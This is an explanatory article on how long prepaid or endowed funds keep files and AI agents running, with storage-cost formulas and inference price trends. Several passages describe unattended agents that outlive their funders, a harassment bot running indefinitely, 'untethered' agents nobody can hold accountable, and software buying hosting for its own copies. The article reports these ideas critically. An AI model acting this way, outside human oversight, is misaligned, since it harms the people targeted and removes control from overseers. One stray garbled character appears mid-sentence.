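# Endowed and prepaid computing: how long software can run after its funders are gone

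## What keeps a program running after its funder is gone

Endowed and prepaid computing is the practice of paying once, in advance, to keep data or a program online for years. The arrangement is meant to continue even if the funder dies, loses interest or goes out of business. Librarians and archivists met this problem early because they want to keep digital files for a century. It now also concerns AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages, buying services or trading. How long such a program lasts without its funder depends partly on the size of the sum and what happens to prices, and partly on the terms set by whoever holds the money and runs the machines.

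*The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) starts from the contrast between paper, which "survives benign neglect well", and bits, which need continual care "and thus a continual flow of money". Disks wear out, and somebody has to buy new ones, copy the data across and pay for the electricity.

### What the money has to buy

A running program needs several things that someone has to pay for. It needs disk space for its code and data, and processor time whenever it does anything. If people or other programs are to reach it, it needs a network address, usually a domain name that someone registers for a fixed number of years and then has to renew. A program built on an AI model also needs inference, which means running the trained model to get output. Providers usually bill inference by the token, a unit of text that the model reads or writes. Finally,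 the payment method has to keep working. If a card expires or a bank closes a dead customer's account, a program with enough money to run for years can stop because nobody can access the funds.

A stored file needs the least upkeep. It costs about the same every month whether or not anyone opens it, and if the provider cuts off access for a week and then restores it, the file is unchanged. The file is lost only if it is deleted, or if its disk fails and there is no copy elsewhere.

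A short script on a rented server that reads a river gauge every hour and posts the level on a web page also needs processor time, but very little. Its yearly bill (the cost of running it for one year at today's prices) barely changes. The script may fail even while that bill is being paid. If the agency that runs the gauge changes its data format, a script that nobody has updated for six years will post nonsense or nothing.

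An AI agent doing the same job might cope with the new format, since the model can read the changed page and find where the number has moved, but the funder's bill then depends on what the agent does. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts five costs: inference, outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees where the agent pays in cryptocurrency, and the inference and tool calls wasted on failed attempts. A file has no real equivalent of that last cost, whereas an agent stuck on a broken login page can spend money all night without getting anything done.

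Running an AI model can also cost far more than storing files. As an example of cheap operation, Qu and colleagues mention a reported cost of about one dollar an hour for the AI model MiniMax M2.5, or about $8,760 a year if it runs around the clock. Storing ten gigabytes of files on Amazon's storage service cost $15 a year at the price that Rosenthal and colleagues quoted in 2012.

### Rented, monetised, endowed, prepaid

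Rosenthal and colleagues sorted long-term storage into three business models, and their scheme carries over to programs fairly well.

In the rented model, the customer pays monthly and the provider can change the rent, so the customer bears the risk that hardware doesn't get cheaper. If the rent rises, or the customer's income stops even temporarily, the data can be permanently lost. At Amazon's 2012 prices, fetching data once cost about as much as storing it for a month, so a customer who could afford to keep files might not be able to afford to read them.

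In the monetised model the provider earns money from the content, as Google did by showing advertisements to people reading their Gmail. People open messages less often as they age, so old messages earn less, and the provider increasingly depends on falling storage costs to justify keeping them. The user pays nothing and has no leverage over the provider.

An endowed file comes with a sum of money that should pay for storing it for its whole life. Rosenthal recounts that by 2010 Princeton had such a service, called "Pay Once, Store Endlessly". The sum depends on forecasts of how fast storage will get cheaper and how much interest the unspent money will earn. If the forecasts are too optimistic, the service eventually cannot afford to keep the data. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that none of the three models they considered has the properties a customer would like.

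Computing needs a fourth entry, the prepaid balance, which is money that a customer deposits with a provider and the provider draws down as it delivers the service. It resembles a small endowment, except that nobody expects it to last forever. The runway, or the time until the money is gone, is the balance divided by the rate of spending.

Suppose a woman rents web hosting for her recordings of a local dialect, and then dies. The provider can charge her card until the bank cancels it, and then suspends her account. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, allows 30 days from suspension to pay the overdue balance. It then closes the account, and 60 days later it makes the closure permanent and deletes the content. The recordings therefore last about three months after the suspension, unless an executor finds and pays the bill.

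If she used a free Google account, there is no bill to go unpaid, but the account could still be deleted for inactivity. Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* says the company reserves the right to delete an account and its data after at least two years without signs of use, such as sign-ins. She could have named up to ten people to receive the data, which might save the recordings but would not keep the web page up.

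A prepaid balance of $300 would keep the page running for five years at today's price, with no action from anyone. An endowment would keep it running past January and past the fifth year, provided the forecasts hold; if they don't, her grandchildren would discover the error.

If the recordings were replaced by an agent that answers visitors' questions about the dialect, the deadlines at AWS and Google would stay the same, but the five-year figure would become a guess, because every question adds an inference charge. A mention in a newspaper could bring enough visitors to use up the balance in a week.

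Rent can also keep a program running longer than anyone wants. A funder who has lost interest but left a company card on file is still paying. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agent stores the instruction it received and not the purpose behind it, so it continues after the person who set it up has moved on. The paper cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting agents down when they were no longer needed. The survey was run for a vendor of control tools, so these figures are rough.

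### Money that a program can hold

In all these arrangements, a person or institution holds the money. With cryptocurrency, the program itself can hold it. Explaining the rest of the subject requires a few terms from that field.

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes such ledgers as tamper-evident, meaning that when the network works properly, nobody can change a recorded transaction without detection. Anyone with an internet connection can use an open blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, without a bank's permission.

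The ledger tracks units of cryptocurrency called coins. A wallet here means the set of cryptographic keys that controls some of those coins, though NIST uses the word for the software or device that stores the keys. Whoever holds the keys can spend the coins. The ledger does not check whether the holder is a person, so a program can have a wallet even though it could not open a bank account.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out by fixed rules. Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents* that no single party, including the author, can alter or stop a smart contract after its release unless the author built in a way to do so. A contract can hold money for decades, but it cannot start itself. It runs only when a transaction triggers it, and transactions carry a fee. Running a large AI model in a smart contract is also impractical, because every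 computer on the network would have to repeat the calculation. An "on-chain" agent therefore usually keeps its money on the blockchain and runs its model elsewhere.

Most cryptocurrencies swing in price, which makes them a poor way to save for next year's server rent. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. According to the Association for Financial Professionals, the issuer backs it with reserves such as cash or easily sold securities. A stablecoin can still fall below its intended value. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it held about $3.3 billion of the reserves behind the stablecoin USDC. USDC dropped to around $0.88 and stayed below $1 until the US deposit insurer guaranteed the bank's deposits, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

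A program on a rented server also risks theft, because the machine's owner could copy its keys and take its coins. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the owner cannot read or alter what runs in it, though the owner can still switch the machine off. A TEE can also issue a cryptographic proof of which code it is running, so outsiders can check that the program is the one they were promised.

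### From StorJ to the bankrupt agent

The idea of software that pays its own costs is nearly as old as Bitcoin. In *StorJ* (December 2011), the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell described a simple file-sharing site. A user sends enough bitcoin for 24 hours of hosting and one download, then uploads the file. The site charges this balance for each day of storage and each byte of traffic, and "anyone can pay to keep a file online." When the balance falls below zero, downloads stop, and if it stays there too long, the site deletes the file.

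Maxwell went beyond an ordinary prepaid balance by letting the site keep its own earnings and spend them on its own hosting, at companies that took bitcoin and sold their services through an electronic interface. A successful copy could pay for further copies elsewhere. This is in effect the monetised model without a company, because the program collects the revenue. Maxwell recognised that the software of 2011 lacked the "sufficiently powerful AI" needed to work out how to install itself with an unfamiliar host. In his design, it would buy that knowledge from people, who would put up the starting costs and get their money back with interest if the new copy did well. A storage company, Storj, later took its name from the concept, according to Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network*.

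The missing part had begun to appear by 2024. That summer the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents that had their own wallets. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) starts from this event. On 2 July the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in *The Atlantic*. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the essay's account of agents doing broad harm online.

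*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the transcript of a podcast from that October, discusses programs that a person can "set and forget". Someone could endow such a program to run for a long time, "like a cemetery plot", and walk away. Blockchains are one way to do this, but Zittrain thought an ordinary purchase would work too, since people already pay for domain names ten years ahead and could buy ten years of computing. His example of the harm was a person who pays $500 for a bot to harass an enemy online, and the bot carries on long after the person has forgotten the grudge.

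Zittrain argues that a subscription does more than raise money. Someone who pays every month has to stay in touch with the program, at least enough to notice the charge, and the payments can be traced to them. A single payment in advance removes that regular check and leaves a much older record to trace. As a substitute, Zittrain proposed a limit borrowed from internet routing, where each packet of data can make only a set number of hops before a router discards it. An agent would likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarted it. A prepaid balance already works a little like this, with the limit in dollars, but the limit is loose because a fall in prices or a stranger's deposit extends it without anyone having decided that the program should run longer.

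According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), an AI agent on a blockchain has no concept of death and "can only go bankrupt". It freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction, and it starts again as soon as anyone adds money, even decades later. That person need not be the owner or an heir, or know what the agent does. An essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution, for instance because its maker has died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design built around an invented technical standard dated 2035, but it presents its claim about bankruptcy as a fact about existing systems and names Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents hold their own wallets.

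Maxwell had said that anyone could pay to keep a file online, but his service still deleted the file if nobody did. Hu and Fangting's account depends on a stronger condition, that nothing essential disappears while the wallet is empty. This is roughly true of the coins and smart contracts as long as somebody keeps the blockchain running, a condition they state themselves. It is a much less safe assumption for everything else. Qu and colleagues point out that shutting down a host can disable an agent that depends on it, whatever the agent's balance, and NIST notes that blockchain systems still rely on ordinary web servers and commercial clouds. An agent whose memory is on a rented server has the same few months as the engineer's recordings. The model it used may no longer be on sale when the money arrives. And if the only copy of its keys was inside a processor that someone has since scrapped,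 nobody, including the donor, can get at the new coins.

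## Calculating how long a sum lasts

Dividing the sum by the yearly bill shows how many years the money will last only if the price never changes and the unspent money earns nothing. Neither is likely over twenty or fifty years, and small yearly changes compound. Accounting for these changes requires four numbers: the sum S, the yearly bill B, the yearly rate g at which prices fall (negative if they rise), and the yearly return r on unspent money.

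### From a yearly bill to a runway

Suppose the provider takes its payment at the start of each year. The first bill is B. A year later the price has fallen by g, so the second bill is B(1 − g). The funder need not set aside that whole amount today, because the money has a year to grow. B(1 − g)/(1 + r) is enough. The ratio between the two bills, in today's money, is therefore

q = (1 − g)/(1 + r)

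The third bill costs Bq² in today's money, the fourth Bq³, and so on. Together the first n bills cost

B + Bq + Bq² + … + Bqⁿ⁻¹ = B(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is below 1, each bill takes less of today's money than the one before. As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is the critical endowment, the smallest sum that never runs out on these assumptions:

B/(1 − q) = B(1 + r)/(r + g)

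Anything smaller runs out eventually. To find out when, set S equal to the cost of the first n bills and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − (S/B)(1 − q)) / ln q

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If prices rise at the same rate as the money grows, q is 1, every bill costs the same in today's money, and the runway is S/B. If prices rise faster than the money grows, q is above 1 and no sum lasts forever.

A $10,000 fund with a first-year bill of $1,000 and no investment return lasts ten years if prices stay flat. If prices rise 10% a year, q is 1.1 and the runway is ln 2/ln 1.1, or about 7.3 years. The first seven bills total $9,487, and the remaining $513 covers about a quarter of the eighth year. If prices fall 30% a year, the critical endowment is only $3,333, so in theory the $10,000 never runs out. The first ten bills total $3,239, and the eleventh is $28.

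| Yearly price change | Runway of $10,000, no return | Critical endowment, no return | Runway of $10,000, 3% return | Critical endowment, 3% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | 7.3 years | none | 7.9 years | none |
| Flat | 10 years | none | 11.6 years | $34,333 |
| Down 5% | 13.5 years | $20,000 | 18.5 years | $12,875 |
| Down 8% | 19.3 years | $12,500 | no end | $9,364 |
| Down 10% | no end | $10,000 | no end | $7,923 |
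| Down 20% | no end | $5,000 | no end | $4,478 |
| Down 30% | no end | $3,333 | no end | $3,121 |

A small difference in how fast prices fall can decide whether the money ever runs out. With no return, $10,000 lasts 24 years if prices fall 9% a year, 44 years if they fall 9.9%, and forever if they fall 10%. Nobody can forecast prices that precisely, so a calculation showing that the money will never run out is unreliable unless the sum is well above the critical endowment.

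A funder has to adjust both the fall in prices and the return for inflation, or neither. Adjusting only the prices makes the money seem to last longer than it will.

### Princeton's six dollars

Princeton's repository for research data used a version of this calculation to set a one-time price for storage. Goldstein and Ratliff (2010) set out the calculation in *DataSpace* under the slogan "Pay Once, Store Forever". They wanted to solve the problem that grants end after a few years, while the data still needs to be stored.

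A data centre buys disks every few years, not every year, so Goldstein and Ratliff counted replacement cycles. With C as the initial cost of the disks, D as the yearly fall in price and R as the number of years between replacements, the total cost is

T = C/(1 − (1 − D)^R)

This formula is the critical endowment with no investment return and with (1 − D)^R in place of q. Princeton's disks cost $1.81 per gigabyte. If they are replaced every four years and prices fall 20% a year, the formula gives $3.07. Tape backup cost an estimated $0.24 per gigabyte a year, which Goldstein and Ratliff expected to fall by 10% a year, so backup adds $2.40. The total was $5.47 per gigabyte, and Princeton charged $6.

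Goldstein and Ratliff called the 20% annual price decline conservative. Advertised drive prices had fallen about 35% a year since 1981 and 23% a year since 2000. But the prices Princeton itself paid between 2003 and 2009 fell only 16% a year for one type of disk and 17% for another. Goldstein and Ratliff expected to make up the difference by switching to cheaper kinds of disk as they appeared; one earlier switch had offered a 65% saving. Without such a switch, the smallest annual decline at which $6 covers the cost is almost exactly 16%. At 10%, the disks and backup would have required $7.66.

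The $6 also left out staff and buildings, which Goldstein and Ratliff proposed to pay for from grant overheads or central university funds. This omission is large. In a keynote address also titled *DataSpace*, Goldstein cites studies that put disk drives at 5% of the total cost of preserving data, with staff making up most of the rest. He argued that one more file takes very little extra staff time, and that this time shrinks as fast as disk prices do, because an administrator who once looked after a gigabyte now looks after a petabyte, a million times as much. The university would still have to keep paying the administrator after the researcher died.

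If the forecast proved wrong, Princeton would recompute the charge each year and "Rob Peter to Pay Paul", in Goldstein's words, as a bank does with old loans made at low interest. He insisted that this was not an endowment model. In practice, later depositors would cover the shortfall on earlier files, so the promise depends on there being later depositors. In *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model*, King objects to some archives' comparison with pension plans, in which today's workers pay for today's retirees, because "old data never dies". The usual reply is that old data is tiny next to new data, but King argues that archives must still estimate when storage will stop getting cheaper, because exponential growth always levels off.

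Customers objected to the price. Goldstein thought this was the most serious objection to the scheme, since a researcher could buy a terabyte drive for $100 and Princeton wanted $5,000 or $6,000 to store the same amount. Abad (2012), in *A Review of 'DataSpace'*, also noted the criticism of the price, but thought it safe to assume that storage would keep getting cheaper. Rosenthal (2014), in *Talk at FAST BoF*, recalls a charge of $3,000 per terabyte, which is close to the disk part of the sum alone. He reasoned that either Princeton was charging double its initial cost, and so paying $1,500 for a terabyte that a shop sold for $50, or it shared his doubts about the forecast.

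Disks bought in 2010 would have been due for their first replacement in 2014. By then, according to the research institute ISSDM (2014), disk was over seven times as expensive as it would have been on the old trend. If the old trend was a fall of 40% a year, that gap means prices had hardly moved in four years. Princeton's formula had reserved $1.26 per gigabyte for all disks after the first set. If Princeton's own price had stayed at $1.81, the first replacement would have used up that reserve and the 53 cents gained by rounding up to $6. Princeton may have avoided this by buying cheaper equipment, since it had been paying far above shop prices.

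The repository lasted until April 2024, when the university library replaced it with Princeton Data Commons, according to Princeton University's *About Princeton's Research Data Repository*. The 2010 terms had allowed for this by promising at least to move the data to another repository and keep its web addresses working. Princeton University's *Welcome to Princeton Data Commons* tells depositors to be ready to pay "any applicable costs" but lists no charge per gigabyte. It is unclear when Princeton stopped charging $6. The university built a separate service, TigerData, for data that researchers are still working on. *Research Data Management Infrastructure at Princeton* (Hillegas and Cowles, 2023) describes it as centrally funded.

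Britain's Royal Veterinary College used the same slogan, "Pay Once, Store Forever", for a shorter promise. Its *Costing Research Data Management* sets a single fee of £500 per terabyte and defines "forever" as 20 years. Another undated version of the page defines it as 10 years, for the same fee. Storing data for 10 years instead of 20 saves the college half the cost if prices are flat, but only about a tenth if they fall 20% a year, because nearly all the spending then comes early. Goldstein made the same point in Princeton's defence, saying that the first three sets of disks account for over 90% of the cost of storing a file forever.

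### Simulating a hundred years

Princeton's formula uses one rate of decline and no return. In their 2012 paper, Rosenthal and colleagues let the return vary. They simulated an endowment to test whether it could keep a unit of data stored for 100 years. The endowment pays for new disks, running costs and copying the data from one generation of storage to the next. The unspent money earns interest at rates modelled on 20 years of inflation-protected US government bonds. The simulation replaces disks after four years, or sooner if newer ones are cheap enough to justify the move.

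Rosenthal and colleagues plotted the chance of success against the size of the endowment, assuming that storage costs fall 25% a year. The chance rises along an S-shaped curve from zero for small endowments to 100% for large ones, and the whole rise occurs over a range equal to about 10% of the critical endowment. If the critical endowment were $5,000, for example, roughly $500 would separate near-certain failure from near-certain success.

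The band is narrow because the interest rate has little effect when prices fall 25% a year. The critical endowment from the formula above is 3.9 yearly bills at a 1% return and 3.5 at a 5% return. But the simulation held the price decline fixed and varied only the interest rate, so the band leaves out uncertainty about future prices, which is much larger. A funder who expects a 25% decline and no return would set aside four yearly bills. If prices then fall by only 10% a year, the money runs out in less than five years, and an endowment 10% larger would have lasted about eight months longer.

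Rosenthal and colleagues then repeated the simulation for many rates of price decline and found the endowment that gave a 98% chance of lasting the century at each rate. Rosenthal (2012), in *Talk at PDA2012*, explains that the required sum barely changes as long as prices fall by more than about 25% a year, but becomes sensitive to the rate below about 15%. In a 2014 talk, he puts the endowment for three disk copies of a terabyte at about $1,000 if prices fall 30% to 40% a year, and about double that at 10%. Princeton's table of factors shows the same pattern. With replacement every four years, the endowment must be 1.1 times the initial cost at a 40% decline, 1.7 times at 20% and 2.9 times at 10%. The same formula gives 5.4 times at 5% and 25 times at 1%.

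Disk prices had fallen 30% to 40% a year for three decades. Those rates are on the flat part of this curve, where a bad forecast did little harm. Rosenthal and colleagues expected prices to fall more slowly in the coming decade, on the steep part of the curve, so archives would need more money and find it harder to predict how much. That forecast held up. Rosenthal (2017) estimated from the purchases of the backup company Backblaze that disk prices had roughly halved between 2013 and 2017, or fallen about 16% a year.

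The rate at which costs fall is easy to get wrong. Kryder's law, which gave the "Kryder rate" its name, describes how many bits fit on a disk, a number that roughly doubled every two years, or grew by 41% a year. If the price of a disk stays the same, the cost per bit halves in two years, which is a fall of 29% a year, not 41%. Rosenthal and colleagues equate a 40% yearly gain in density with a 40% yearly fall in cost. If the money earns no return, the critical endowment is 2.5 times the first year's bill at a 40% decline and 3.4 times at 29%. Price can also stop tracking density, for instance when manufacturers raise their margins, and Rosenthal (2012) accepted the criticism that his work had conflated the two.

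Prices can also jump. Floods in Thailand in 2011 destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make disk drives, and prices doubled almost immediately. Rosenthal and colleagues simulated a spike in which disk costs double for one year and then resume their fall, and calculated the endowment needed for a 95% chance of lasting 100 years. The spike made little difference when costs were falling quickly, but raised the required sum considerably when they were falling slowly. The increase was largest if the spike came in year four, when the archive had to replace its old disks at the higher price. The真 spike lasted longer than the simulated one, as Rosenthal found prices still far above where they would otherwise have been more than two years after the floods.

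Rosenthal and colleagues warned that nobody had checked these prototypes against real-world data and that readers should not rely on the results. They trusted comparisons between cases more than any particular sum, because a different model of interest rates could change the sums greatly. But the steep rise at slow rates of decline does not depend on their simulation, because it follows from dividing by r + g when both are small.

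### What the formula leaves out

Using a single rate of decline for the whole bill assumes that every part of it gets cheaper at the same rate, but some parts may not get cheaper at all. *Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage* simulates a disk drive that costs $150, lasts seven years, draws five watts and needs an hour of attention a year. At the paper's rates of 12.78 cents per kilowatt-hour and $50 an hour, the drive uses about $39 of electricity over its life and $350 of labour, which is more than twice its purchase price. The electricity and labour costs fall per gigabyte only because each new drive holds more, so they would stop falling if drives stopped getting denser. Rosenthal and colleagues expected density to reach a physical limit eventually, because heat can flip the magnetism of a very small bit. They thought disks might reach that limit as soon as 2030 if density grew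 by 20% a year.

Even a small fixed cost can change how long the money lasts. In the earlier example, $10,000 could pay a $1,000 annual bill that fell 30% a year forever. If $200 of that bill is electricity and labour that never get cheaper, the other $800 still falls 30% a year and costs $2,667 in total, however long the program runs. That leaves $7,333 to pay $200 a year, which lasts about 37 years. With a 2% return it lasts about 66 years, and with 3% it lasts forever. The return hardly mattered while the whole bill was falling, but it determines whether the money runs out once part of the bill is fixed.

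Returns are also uncertain, and planning around the average return can understate the endowment needed. At flat prices, the critical endowment is 34 yearly bills if the money earns 3% a year, 21 if it earns 5% and 101 if it earns 1%. If returns of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average requirement is 61 bills, far more than the 34 implied by the average return of 3%. A funder who sets aside 34 bills and earns 1% runs out in about 42 years. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore simulated many possible paths of interest rates. They also cite research by Andrew Haldane and Richard Davies showing that people who pick a single rate tend to pick one that is unrealistically high.

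A one-time storage price may reflect an institution's assumptions about investment returns and future prices. Duke University Libraries' *Pricing for Storage in the DDR* lists storage beyond a free allowance at $0.282 per gigabyte a year, or $7.05 once for "perpetual preservation", which equals 25 annual payments. If the annual price stays the same, the $7.05 will last forever only if it earns about 4.2% a year. If it earns nothing, the annual price would have to fall by 4% a year.

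The same multiple appears in retirement planning, where a common rule allows people to spend 4% of their savings in the first year and the same amount, adjusted for inflation, each year after. Finke, Pfau and Blanchett, in an abstract reproduced by Digital Scholarship, estimated that this plan fails about 6% of the time over 30 years if returns match their historical average, and much more often if returns are lower. Archives are meant to last longer than 30 years, but the people who run them, unlike retirees, can hope for falling prices. In an earlier version of its price list, Duke University Libraries charged $0.515 a year or $12.88 forever. At the later yearly price, that $12.88 would pay for nearly 46 years even if it earned no interest.

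Falling costs make a sum last longer only if the provider passes them on. Rosenthal and colleagues compared four cloud storage services from their launch to 2012 and found that prices had fallen by 3% a year at Amazon and Microsoft and not at all at Google and Rackspace, while raw disk prices had dropped by at least 30% a year over three decades. The 3% figure slightly understates Amazon's cuts, because Amazon had also added cheaper rates for very large customers, and its rate for the largest had fallen by about 10% a year. Rosenthal and colleagues attributed the slow decline to the cost of switching providers. A customer with 135 terabytes in Amazon's cheaper storage class would pay $10,750 to move the data out, which is more than a month's rent, plus the cost of staff time. A competitor would have to be far cheaper to attract that customer, and Amazon could then undercut it.

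At Amazon's price of about 13 cents per gigabyte a month, falling 3% a year, Rosenthal's simulation required an endowment of $29,000 per terabyte. (His talk gives the price as yearly, but Amazon charged it monthly.) The formula gives almost the same figure for a yearly bill of $1,560 and a return of 2.5%. If Amazon had passed on a 30% yearly decline in costs, about $4,900 would have been enough. In the formula, g must therefore be the rate at which the provider's own price falls, and a funder who has died cannot move the program to a cheaper provider.

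Finally, the formula assumes that the program uses the same amount of service every year, which archives rarely do. In 2014 Rosenthal combined forecasts of 60% yearly growth in demand for storage and 20% yearly growth in disk density, and found that keeping everything would cost over 20 times as much after ten years. An AI agent may also use more as prices fall, by taking on longer tasks or answering more visitors. If usage grows by a fraction u each year, q becomes (1 − g)(1 + u)/(1 + r). If prices fall 30% a year, usage grows 40% a year and the money earns no return, q is 0.98, and the $10,000 that would last indefinitely with constant usage lasts eleven years.

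## Estimating how fast AI inference gets cheaper

How quickly an AI agent gets cheaper to run depends largely on how fast the price of inference falls. Published estimates of that decline range from almost nothing to 99.9% a year, partly because researchers have measured different prices.

### One model, one ability, the best model or an hour of GPU

In March 2023, OpenAI charged $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4, assuming that three-quarters of the tokens were input and the rest output. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on a test of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The price of GPT-4-level performance on that test had fallen by 99.7% in 21 months.

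The price of GPT-4 itself had not changed, so the price for a program that kept using it would have stayed at $37.50. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its data for *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) list each price change as a new entry, and GPT-4 has only one.

Customers who always want the best model face a different trend. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for its flagship, Claude Fable 5.2. In the same three-to-one mix, that comes to $16 per million tokens, 57% less than GPT-4 cost at launch, a fall of about 21% a year. Claude Fable 5.2 is also far more capable than GPT-4.

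Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A funder who runs one doesn't pay per token, but has to pay by the hour to rent a GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on.

An unattended program's costs depend on how its funder set it up. If its code specifies a model and a provider, it pays the price of that model. If it runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it pays GPU rent. Most published estimates track the price of a fixed level of ability. A program pays that price only if somebody keeps moving it to cheaper models or it can move itself. The price of the best model affects the cost of starting a new program, and affects later costs only if the program upgrades.

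### What researchers have measured

Researchers usually report either the factor by which a price falls in a year or the time it takes to halve. A price that falls by a factor of F in a year declines by 1 − 1/F, so a tenfold fall is a 90% decline and a fiftyfold fall is a 98% decline. A price that halves every h years declines by 1 − 2^(−1/h) each year.

Epoch AI used six benchmarks, or standard tests, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and chat. For each benchmark, it chose scores that well-known models had reached, tracked the cheapest models that matched each score over time, and fitted a trend to their prices. Prices fell ninefold per year in the slowest trend and 900-fold in the fastest, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest trends began after January 2024, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

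These estimates rest on 36 distinct prices, and Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four. With so little data, the results depend heavily on how the line is fitted. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold per year according to the fitted line, but 27-fold per year if calculated from the first and last prices. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* reports a much wider spread on a coding benchmark called Aider Polyglot. The cost of reaching a given score halved every 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months, depending on the type of regression, so the same data gives yearly falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold or 3,200-fold.

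Epoch AI's table also suggests that the price of a given ability falls more slowly the longer that ability has been available. The price of matching GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on general knowledge fell about 17-fold a year from November 2021 to December 2023, then about 3.5-fold a year over the next ten months. By October 2024, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3 was also the cheapest that matched its successor, GPT-3.5, at $0.07 per million tokens. The table listed no worse model at a lower price, so a buyer with modest needs could no longer save money by accepting one.

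In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what each model cost to complete a whole benchmark. Prices per token can mislead because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so a model with a low token price can still be expensive to use. Epoch AI had left reasoning models out, but Gundlach and colleagues included them. They took token prices from archived copies of a price-comparison site, from April 2024 to October 2025, and had 138 prices for 93 models on the science benchmark alone.

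Gundlach and colleagues base their main estimate only on models that, when released, no earlier model beat on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on science questions, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on software engineering. The software engineering figure is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. They summarise the range as a five- to tenfold fall each year, or 80% to 90%.

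To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. The price of the cheapest of these fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance was getting 30% cheaper a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a roughly threefold yearly fall due to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total fall and hardware for the rest. The estimate assumes that hosts' profit margins stayed about the same.

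Rates of decline vary widely around the averages. Among models grouped by science score, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold, or 41%, for the lowest. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that were good value, prices on science questions fell 1.2-fold, or 18%, with a confidence interval that included a price increase.

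Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated slower declines from 62 launch prices and later price records between 2020 and 2026. Du sorted models into economy, mid-tier and flagship, and fitted a steady percentage decline to input token prices in each tier. Economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years, or declines of 47% and 36% a year. The fitted half-life for flagship prices was 3.59 years, equivalent to a decline of 18% a year, but the trend explains only 3% of the variation in those prices. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at about 30 times the price of GPT-4o, released nine months earlier.

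The other two trends are also weak, explaining 19% of the variation for economy models and 31% for the mid tier. Du's mid tier is supposed to contain models that cost $0.50 to $5 per million input tokens, but its curve starts at about $61 and passes through GPT-4 at $30. Because the tiers are defined by price, the trend doesn't change when a new model offers much more for the same money. Du's figures are therefore closer to what customers pay as they move to better models within a tier than to the price of a fixed level of ability.

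Du also calculated how much quality a dollar bought, using a rough quality score for each model. Quality per dollar rose about fourfold during 2024, but only 3.5% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found rapid progress over a period that includes most of that year, so the slowdown may come from Du's choice of models. Both attribute most of the fall in cost to software and model design, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a quarter of it to hardware, while Du attributes none of it to GPUs.

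| Source and price measured | Reported rate | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: fixed score, fastest trend | 900-fold a year | 99.9% |
| Epoch AI: fixed score, median trend | 50-fold a year | 98% |
| Epoch AI: fixed score, slowest trend | 9-fold a year | 89% |
| Gundlach and colleagues: fixed score, good buys | 5- to 10-fold a year | 80–90% |
| Gundlach and colleagues: share due to algorithms | about 3-fold a year | 67% |
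| Gundlach and colleagues: weakest group of models | 1.7-fold a year | 41% |
| Gundlach and colleagues: all open-weight models, science | 1.2-fold a year | 18% |
| Du: economy models | half-life 1.10 years | 47% |
| Du: mid-tier models | half-life 1.55 years | 36% |
| Du: flagships | half-life 3.59 years | 18%, no clear trend |

### Prices in 2026

List prices moved in both directions in 2026. In April OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for its new GPT-5.5, about twice the price of GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded the launch prices of the GPT-5.6 series that followed. The flagship Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5, the mid-range Terra cost $2.50 and $15, and the small Luna cost $1 and $6.

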